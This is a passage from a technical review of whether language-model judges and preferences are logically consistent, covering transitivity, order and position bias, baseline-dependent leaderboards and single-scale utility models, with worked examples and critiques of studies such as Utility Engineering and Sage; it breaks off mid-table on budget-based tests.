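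*Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* uses a baseline of this kind on 120 pairs of questions. It measures how often four models contradict themselves under fixed instructions, then changes the instructions between the two questions in each pair. The rate roughly doubled, so about half of the contradictions with changed instructions would probably have occurred anyway.

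Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), whose test questions include finance problems, the odds of an error were about eight times higher where a model's answers were inconsistent, but 60% of all errors (1,213 of 2,014) occurred where the answers were consistent.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues ran each model once at that setting, and they note that some commercial services still return slightly different replies to the same request. Gu and Chen couldn't use temperature zero for o4-mini, the top scorer on CRTBench, because it has no temperature control. Its score therefore includes some sampling noise that is mostly absent from the other models' scores.

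## Do a model's pairwise choices form a ranking?

A model's pairwise choices mostly form a ranking if the items differ clearly in quality. When the items are close, a judge model's choice often depends on which one the prompt shows first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when the same model had written all the answers.

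### Three tests and a worked example

Liu and colleagues test three properties: transitivity, order invariance (which they call commutativity) and negation invariance. Suppose a model compares N items two at a time. Write F(x, y) for the item it picks as better when the prompt shows x first, and G(x, y) for the item it picks as worse. The three scores are

- transitivity over K items = (1 ÷ M) × Σ [the sample has no cycle], summed over M samples of K items
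- order invariance = (2 ÷ N(N − 1)) × Σ [F(x, y) = F(y, x)], summed over all pairs
- negation invariance = (1 ÷ N(N − 1)) × Σ [G(x, y) ≠ F(x, y)], summed over all pairs in both orders

Each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. A cycle is a chain of choices that leads back to its start. Liu and colleagues draw at most 1,000 samples, because large sets contain too many to check.

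The next table gives one model's invented choices among four summaries.

| Pair | Better, first order | Better, swapped | Worse, first order | Worse, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | B | B |
| A, C | C | C | A | A |
| A, D | A | A | A | D |
| B, C | B | C | C | B |
| B, D | B | B | D | D |
| C, D | C | D | D | D |

The winner stays the same in four of the six pairs when the order is swapped, so order invariance is 67%. The model should never pick the same summary as both better and worse, but it does so in two of the twelve comparisons, once with A and D in the first order and once with C and D in the swapped order. Negation invariance is therefore 83%.

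With the choices in the first order, only one of the four possible groups of three summaries forms a cycle (A, B and C), so transitivity over three items is 75%. Over four items it is zero, because the only group of four contains that cycle. With the swapped choices, two groups of three form cycles (A, C and D, and B, C and D), so transitivity over three items drops to 50%.

### What chance would produce

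Five items make ten pairs. Each pair has two possible winners, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choice, and only 5! = 120 of them match a ranking. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would therefore avoid cycles in 11.7% of samples. The general formula is

K! ÷ 2^(K(K − 1)/2).

Liu and colleagues give the number of patterns as 2^K, which must be a mistake, because five items would then have only 32 patterns, fewer than the 120 possible rankings.

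A tester also needs to know how far ordinary mistakes lower the score. Suppose a judge has a definite ranking in mind but picks the wrong item in a share e of comparisons, at random. With three items ranked A, B, C, a cycle appears if the judge gets only A against C wrong, or gets both other pairs wrong and that one right. The probability is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e), which simplifies to e(1 − e). The same reasoning extends to larger samples:

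| Items in the sample | Coin tosses (%) | 10% slips (%) | 5% slips (%) | 2% slips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 91 | 95 | 98 |
| 4 | 38 | 75 | 86 | 94 |
| 5 | 12 | 55 | 74 | 89 |

A score of 75% is no better than chance over three items, but over five items it is a sign of a fairly consistent judge, so scores for different sample sizes can't be compared directly.

### Results for ten models

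Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on three tasks. In SummEval, the model decides which of two summaries is more coherent, for 100 texts with 16 summaries each. In NovelEval, it decides which of two passages is more relevant to a query, for 21 queries with 20 passages each. In CaTeRS, it decides whether one event in a short story happens after another, for 70 sets of at least seven events. Six of the models scored as follows on SummEval. "Agreement" is the share of pairs where the model matched human judgments.

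| Model | Agreement (%) | Transitivity, 5 items (%) | Order invariance (%) | Negation invariance (%) | Transitivity with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 88.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 76.1 | 48.9 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 72.7 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 79.4 |
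| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8 | 94.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 | 74.0 |

Llama-3-8B's choices rarely formed cycles, but its answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?" were consistent with each other only about as often as expected by chance. Models tended to be more consistent on CaTeRS, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about time and cause are less subjective.

The Llama-2-7B figures may contain a copying error, because 57.5 appears four times in the model's row of the full results, for agreement and order invariance on both SummEval and NovelEval. Mistral-7B also has high transitivity and low order invariance, and its figures are not in doubt for this reason.

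When models reasoned step by step before each choice, transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model applies slightly different standards each time it reasons. On SummEval, average transitivity across the ten models fell from 90.8% to 64.1%, but average agreement with people barely changed, from 65.6% to 65.5%. This suggests that the extra cycles did not come from worse judgment.

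### A perfectly transitive judge that ignores the texts

Position bias is a model's tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt. This bias alone can produce a perfect ranking, regardless of what the items say. For example, if a model always picks the first item shown, and a tester asks about each pair once with the lower-numbered item first, then item 1 beats every other item, item 2 beats all but item 1, and so on.

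The procedure that Liu and colleagues describe in an appendix would give this judge 100%. It goes through the items in order, compares each with the later ones, and records one winner per pair. In another appendix, they say they collected answers in both orders, but they don't explain how they would combine the two sets of answers into one graph.

Liu and colleagues must have built the graph from one order or merged the two in some way, because Mistral-7B scores 95.1% on transitivity but only 59.9% on order invariance. If the graph included both answers for every pair, any pair whose winner changed with the order would create a cycle between two items. A sample could then pass only if the model chose the same winner in both orders for all ten pairs, so transitivity could never be higher than order invariance.

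The table shows what three simple strategies would score if transitivity uses one order.

| Strategy | Transitivity, 5 items (%) | Order invariance (%) | Negation invariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Always pick the first item | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat the longer text as better | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Real models fall between these extremes. Llama-2-7B's transitivity of 88.3% is about what a judge with a firm ranking and 2% random errors would get. But the model changed its choice on 42.5% of pairs when the order changed, so a habit of favoring one position probably kept its choices mostly free of cycles. Transitivity should therefore always be reported with order invariance, and preferably calculated from choices averaged over both orders.

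This kind of position habit may also explain part of the drop with reasoning. A model that answers immediately can rely on a fixed habit, while one that reasons first varies more from comparison to comparison. The evidence is mixed, because average order invariance on SummEval fell from 66.2% to 63.8% with reasoning instead of rising. If reasoning did weaken the position habit, random variation must have replaced it.

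Random variation produces cycles, as the table of slips shows. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that transitivity is linked to giving the same answer on repeated runs. They also reworded the comparison prompt in ten ways. A model generally agreed more with people under the wordings where its choices depended less on the order of the options, though this link was weaker for Gemma-2-9B than for Llama-3-8B.

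### Does transitivity help a model sort?

Comparing all 16 summaries of a text with one another takes 120 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 49 because it infers the rest. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. Those inferences are only safe if the judge's choices are transitive.

PairS ranks items using a merge sort in which a language model makes the comparisons. Liu and colleagues ran it with five models on SummEval and measured how well the resulting rankings correlated with human ones. A score of 100 would mean the rankings were identical. The calibrated version asks the model about each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities.

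| Model | Agreement (%) | Transitivity (%) | Order invariance (%) | PairS | PairS, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 59.9 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 76.1 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 96.2 | 71.0 | 38.9 | 41.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more transitive models sort better. They cite Phi-3-mini, which sorted better than GPT-3.5 despite agreeing slightly less with people. But its lead was only 0.4 points before calibration, and Mistral-7B, the second most transitive model, sorted worst. Across the five models, PairS scores have a rank correlation of 0.3 with transitivity and 0.9 with agreement with people. In this experiment, sorting well seems to depend mainly on judging single pairs well.

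There is better evidence that calibration helps position-biased models most. Phi-3-mini's order invariance is 46.9% in this table but 66.9% in the main results for the same task, and the conclusion holds with either figure. With the lower one, models with less order invariance always gain more from calibration, and with the higher one, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B swap places in the order-invariance ranking but the rank correlation is still 0.9.

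### Why a leaderboard can depend on its baseline

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. This saves comparisons, but it assumes that the choice of baseline doesn't matter.

A judge's pairwise choices don't form a ranking if they contain a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A is the baseline, C beats it and B loses to it, so C ranks above B. With B as the baseline, A ranks above C, and with C as the baseline, B ranks above A. These three leaderboards can't all be right, and the judge's choices give no reason to prefer one of them.

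Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge model's pairwise choices form a ranking, using 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences. They then made 20 leaderboards, each with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank on all 20 leaderboards. On average, two leaderboards gave the same rank to 61% of the models.

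GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, each won half of the comparisons between them. GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons against Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo leads when Claude 3 Opus is.

Xu and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to non-transitive judgments, but they found no cycle among the 20 models' average win rates. Cycles aren't even necessary. Suppose a judge ranks four models perfectly on each of two questions:

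- On the first question, P is best, followed by X, Q and Y.
- On the second question, X is best, followed by Q, Y and P.

P beats X once and Q never does, so P ranks higher when X is the baseline. Q beats Y twice and P beats it once, so Q ranks higher when Y is the baseline. The ranking changes with the baseline because the models are good at different things, even though the judge never contradicts itself.

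In a round-robin tournament, every model meets every other. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength, to all the results and compared the ranking with people's votes on the site Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. The round robin raised it from 82.1% to 86.3%, with both methods corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. This is a small improvement, since 20 models form 190 pairs and the number in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13.

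A round robin removes the dependence on a single opponent, but it does not make the judge transitive, and the result can still depend on which models take part. In the example above, P and Q tie, each winning three of their six comparisons. If Y leaves the tournament, P leads Q by two wins to one.

A full round robin also takes many comparisons, since each new model has to be matched against all the others. Xu and colleagues propose SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer. It matches a new model first with a random opponent, then with the models whose estimated strength is closest to its own. A model joining a leaderboard of 20 would be compared with 5 opponents, and SWIM's rankings matched human votes almost as well as those from a full round robin.

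### Cycles, ties and near-ties

Most of the violations that Xu and colleagues counted involved ties. They treated a comparison as a tie if the judge's average preference was between 47.5% and 52.5%, so a judge that rates A equal to B, B equal to C, and A above C counts as non-transitive. The table shows the share of instructions that had a violation, with and without the tie rule.

| Models compared | Judge | With tie rule (%) | Without tie rule (%) |
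|---|---|---|---|
| Three of very different ability | GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98 | 0.25 |
| Three of similar ability | GPT-4-Turbo | 8.45 | 2.86 |
| Three of very different ability | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Three of similar ability | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo under the tie rule, which counts preferences near 50% as ties, but about as consistent without it. Position bias affected at least one of its comparisons for more than 96% of instructions, and averaging the two orders put many of its preferences near 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, decided the small differences that remained and so produced few cycles.

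A tie contradiction can be reasonable. A reader might find A and B too close to separate, and likewise B and C, but still see that A is better than C, because two small differences can add up to a visible one. This explanation doesn't apply to a true cycle.

Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause of violations and that a judge's standards can behave like rock, paper, scissors when answers are close. Their counts give this little support. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three similar models, it kept the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions, and only one of these had a violation. The other 588 instructions had 67 violations. Step-by-step reasoning raised the number of instructions where order changed no verdict from 217 to 301, but it also raised the total number of violations from 68 to 153. Most of the increase came from instructions where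 order changed at least one verdict.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found that most violations come from ties. It studies a further conflict, in which a judge gives one answer a higher score but doesn't prefer it in a direct comparison. This happens partly because a five-point scale is coarse. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. Both get a 4, the most likely score, though the judge clearly favours the first.

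The TrustJudge method uses a finer scale and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. On the original scale, this averaging would give 4.4 and 3.6 here. For comparisons, one version adds up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, and transitivity violations fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

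Some of that second improvement comes from having fewer ties. The original procedure recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed, and TrustJudge breaks many of those ties, which leaves fewer chances for tie contradictions even if its judgments are no better. Wang and colleagues report that exact-match accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. But their measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking ties at random would also raise it. A comparison with random tie-breaking would show how much the probabilities add.

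### Training judges on cleaner rankings

Human preference data also contain contradictions, and models trained on them may learn to contradict themselves. Liu and colleagues' method, REPAIR, removes the contradictions before training. For each item it calculates

win–loss rate = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons.

It ranks the items by this rate and writes a new set of comparisons that agree with the ranking, including pairs that nobody compared. An optional last step adds the reversed questions ("which is worse?").

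They tested REPAIR on 14,800 human comparisons of summaries, after flipping 10% of the labels at random to simulate noise. REPAIR turned these into 30,900 consistent comparisons, or 61,800 with the reversed questions. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each version of the data.

| Training data | Agreement (%) | Transitivity, 5 items (%) | Order invariance (%) | Negation invariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
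| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| REPAIR with reversed questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Ordinary training on the noisy data produced most of the gain in transitivity and order invariance. REPAIR added about three points to each, and agreement with people stayed near 70%. Negation invariance improved only when training included the reversed questions, so training the model to pick the better summary did not make it more consistent when asked for the worse one.

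REPAIR also creates more training data, which could account for its advantage. To check, Liu and colleagues cut the repaired set to the size of the noisy one. Transitivity was still higher with the repaired set (96.3% against 92.4% in that run), but agreement was lower (69.1% against 71.3%). With only 200 test examples, the two-point difference in agreement could easily be due to chance.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cleaned training data by removing inconsistent comparisons. They collected verdicts from a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, and found groups of answers whose verdicts formed cycles. They ranked the answers within each group by wins and dropped the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. A smaller model trained on the rest had a non-transitivity score of 50.5%, compared with 64.3% when trained on all the data. Removing 20% at random had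 little effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts were removed. Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

Those scores are much higher than Xu and colleagues' 4% to 8%, but they measure something else. ELSPR measures the share of answers that belong to a cycle of any length, and treats a pair as a two-way tie if swapping the order of the two answers changes the verdict. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on their order. The tie links the bottom of the ranking back to the top, so all seven answers count as non-transitive and the score is 100%, even though only one of the 21 pairs is unstable. The 68% that Yu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Max therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of its choices were contradictory.

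### Scoring judges without human labels

Feng and colleagues built Sage, a suite that rates judges by consistency alone. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge sees each pair in both orders and may declare a tie. In the easy set, six models of different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, to reflect how developers use a judge to choose among one model's outputs.

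The first score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, which may include ties.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy (%) | Conflicting pairs, hard (%) | Changes needed, hard | Fewest possible changes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 | 4.08 | 3.75 |
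| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 39.6 | 6.36 | 5.94 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 57.3 | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 | 6.52 | 4.98 |

Feng and colleagues write that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That figure matches their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version of GPT-5 in their results, GPT-5-Chat, was inconsistent in 43.6% of them.

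The second score is meant to test logic across the whole set of answers, but it mostly repeats the first. If the two verdicts on a pair conflict, at least one has to change, so the second score can't be lower than 15 times the first. The last column gives that minimum, calculated from the reported figures. GPT-5-Chat needed only 0.16 changes per question beyond that minimum. Once the right verdict is chosen from each conflicting pair, nearly everything else fits a ranking. For these judges, random variation and sensitivity to order are far bigger problems than cycles.

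The human figures aren't a fair comparison. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier answer. Conflicting answers may therefore mean that two people disagree, even if each is consistent.

Judges that were more consistent on Sage also tended to make fewer errors on two benchmarks with answer keys, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89 across thirteen models. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, since one that always declared a tie or always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on Sage.

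Feng and colleagues also tried to make judges more consistent. They suspected that a model changes its criteria from one pair to the next, so they had it write criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Conflicting verdicts fell by 16%, and the number of changes needed fell by 11%. More reasoning effort also helped GPT-OSS-120B, whereas step-by-step prompts made the older models in Liu and colleagues' tests less transitive. The two studies used different models and different scores, so they don't show whether newer models reason more consistently or whether the tests respond differently to reasoning.

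## Can a model's choices be explained by a single scale of value?

A single scale usually predicts which of two outcomes a model will pick. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted 28 such scales, which on average predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. A single scale does worse at explaining how often a model picks each option, or the dollar value it gives an item.

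A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Unlike a ranking, which only puts outcomes in order, it can also show how strongly one outcome is preferred to another. If one utility function explains a model's choices, a researcher can use it to predict choices the model has not yet faced.

### Fitting a scale to noisy choices

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers can't infer a scale of value directly from their choices. Random utility models account for this by assuming that each outcome has a fixed value, that every comparison adds random noise to that value, and that the language model picks the outcome with the higher resulting value.

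In the Thurstone model, the noise follows a bell curve. If outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. The Bradley–Terry model, which Xu and colleagues used for their leaderboard, gives each outcome a single score θ and no variance of its own:

P(x over y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ(x) − θ(y)))).

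To fit either model, a program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the observed choices are as probable as possible. Suppose a language model picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time. A Thurstone model with all variances set to 1 would place A one point above B and B one point above C. A would then be two points above C, so the language model should pick A over C 92% of the time.

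Researchers can test predictions like this on pairs left out of the fitting. Held-out accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the model more often picks the outcome with the higher fitted value. Arbitrary choices would give about 50%, even if the scale fit the original choices well. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that a model's choices follow a common order. It doesn't show where that order comes from, since a model that always picked the longer description would score 100%.

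### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. In each forced-choice prompt, they described two outcomes, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They showed every pair in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times.

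The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the program starts with a random selection of pairs and fits a Thurstone model. It then chooses more pairs, favoring outcomes that have close estimated values and few comparisons so far.

The models ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, were more decisive, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. Their choices also formed fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

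Some of that trend may come from larger models being more decisive. If a model is indifferent between two outcomes, no scale can predict its choice more than half the time. Suppose a small model were indifferent on 40% of pairs and a large one on 10%. A perfect scale would predict 80% of the small model's choices and 95% of the large one's, even if both ordered the remaining pairs equally well. Near-ties also produce cycles. But decisiveness can't be the whole explanation, because if a model chose firmly but at random from pair to pair, a scale would still predict only 50% of its held-out choices.

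In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, a model's choice sometimes depended on the order of the options. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utility functions then fit much better. They take the improvement as strong evidence that models answer this way to express indifference. However, an ordinary position bias, strong enough to override weak preferences, would produce the same improvement.

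A utility function should cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. If a model values $100 at 2 and $0 at 0, a 50% chance of each should be worth 1. The gap between the value of such a gamble and the average value of its outcomes was also smaller in more capable models.

### From a scale to an exchange rate

The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* need more than an order. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this figure, they asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve for each:

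U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people. They then found the numbers at which two countries' curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

rate = e^((difference in b) ÷ a).

Small errors in the difference can change the exchange rate a lot, because the rate grows exponentially with the difference. For example, if the slope were 0.5, a difference of 1.15 would give a rate of 10, but an error of 0.2 in the difference could move the rate to about 7 or 15. The exchange rate therefore depends on the exact spacing of the scale, which held-out accuracy hardly tests.

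### What one scale implies about frequencies

If all outcomes have the same amount of noise, a single scale restricts how often a model can pick each option. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The gap in value between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates, here 80%. This rule is called strong stochastic transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter and predicts about 90%, because it multiplies the odds (7 to 3 times 4 to 1 is about 9 to 1).

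The table shows what different results for A against C would mean.

| A picked over C | Pairs that the ranking A-B-C predicts | Strong stochastic transitivity | Fits Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 of 3 | Holds | Yes |
| 82% | 3 of 3 | Holds | No |
| 60% | 3 of 3 | Fails by 20 points | No |
| 40% | 2 of 3 | Fails by 40 points | No |

In the third row, a ranking predicts every winner even though the frequencies rule out a single scale with equal noise. Only the last row contains a cycle.

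*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used this rule to test seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and so 1,225 pairs. Depending on the task, the models had to pick the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person whom a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas.

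Real frequencies will sometimes break the rule by chance, because each comes from a limited number of answers. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two scores into a win probability. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so the test doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and measured the average shortfall over all groups of three items:

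shortfall = max(0, larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C) − P(A over C)).

The real choices had a larger shortfall than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues used four wordings for each task, some of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian. They showed the items in both orders and labelled them with random letters. These differences between prompts could have caused the conflicts, so the team repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The violations persisted in all eight for every model and task they list.

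The violations varied widely in size. On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess over chance was between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter. An excess that small could come from the method, because average win rates are a reliable proxy for the underlying scores only when those scores are fairly close together.

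Chawla and colleagues also claim too much when they say all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the rule. Thurstone's model can break it if some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose A has an average value of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. A then beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92%, but A beats C only 74%. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate variance for each outcome, so a failed test doesn't necessarily refute their model. A genuine cycle would refute it, because in Thurstone's model the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

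### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several rankings, each coherent in itself. The three readers described earlier, whose majority choices formed a cycle, show how this could happen. A model could pick one of their rankings at random, with equal probability, each time it answers.

| Ranking | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks C over A |
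|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B-C-A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C-A-B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of answers | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each option in the cycle then beats the next one two thirds of the time. A single scale with equal noise would require A to beat C at least two thirds of the time, but A beats C only one third of the time.

A mixture of rankings can't explain every cycle. Any ranking can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the three shares can't add up to more than 2. If a model made each choice 90% of the time, the shares would add up to 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Frequencies like those in the table also don't prove that several rankings exist. A model that had no rankings, but picked the favoured item in each pair two thirds of the time, would give identical results. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they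 had several rankings.

Their mixture Bradley–Terry model gives each ranking k a weight π, a set of scores θ and a share α of answers that are coin tosses:

P(x over y) = Σ π(k) × [α(k) ÷ 2 + (1 − α(k)) ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ(x, k) − θ(y, k))))].

The fit allows up to five rankings, each with a weight. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings, which equals 3 for three equal weights and approaches 1 as one ranking's weight approaches 100%. People's votes on the moral dilemmas split into rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. In the largest group of votes, people chose to spare children and pregnant women, and in the second they chose to spare doctors and executives. Unlike each model's answers, which came from a single system, these votes came from many people.

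The next table compares the effective number of rankings with the typical excess shortfall, in percentage points.

| Model | Moral dilemmas: excess | Moral dilemmas: rankings | Half-lives: excess | Half-lives: rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
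| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

OLMo 3 7B had the largest violations on half-lives, but the fit found only one ranking. Across all tasks, eight of the 28 fits for language models found a single ranking even though the choices broke the rule. A single ranking with coin tosses can't break the rule, so the mixture doesn't explain the inconsistency in these cases. The model may instead respond to particular pairs in ways that no ranking captures.

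The mixture is more useful for prediction. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from the other four. In most cases the mixture matched or beat the single-ranking versions, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The extra rankings improved predictions on unseen pairs, so they captured more than noise.

The number of rankings is less certain than the predictions. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but five less reliably, so the estimate of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 is best read as "many". Noise that affects several items together could also look like extra rankings.

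A model with more than one ranking doesn't necessarily have more than one set of values. On US city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Population is a factual question, so the rankings must reflect unstable knowledge.

### How a scale can fit well and still fail

Held-out accuracy depends only on which option the model chooses more often. Strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how much more often the model chooses it, so choices with perfect held-out accuracy can still violate strong stochastic transitivity.

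Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to zero when they asked for preferences, so their scales couldn't have revealed such a failure. At that setting, a model that would otherwise pick A 60% of the time looks the same as one that would pick it 99%.

Accuracy also depends on how easy the pairs are to predict. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four sets of outcomes, the outcomes save varying numbers of people or animals, so some choices are easy to predict, such as one between saving 1,000 people and saving one. Average accuracy was 98.6% for outcomes that save people of different religions, where the numbers run up to 1,000, and 92.1% for political policies, which involve no such counts. Since accuracy was still high for policies, easy counts can't explain all of it.

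The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are also very different from one another, while Chawla and colleagues compared jokes with jokes and cities with cities. Choices between similar items are closer, so even a small inconsistency can change which item the model picks. The two studies also used different models, and the largest in *Utility Engineering* is more than ten times the size of any that Chawla and colleagues tested.

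A rejected scale can therefore still be a good summary. It is reliable enough to predict that a model will prefer less poverty to a kayak, but much less reliable for calculating exchange rates, because these depend on the gaps between options on the scale. If a model's answers mix several rankings, a rate calculated from their average may not match any of them.

### Choices within a budget

Economists have an older test for a single scale, which uses purchases instead of choices between pairs. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on each of two days, and prices differ between the days.

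| Day | Apple price | Pear price | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

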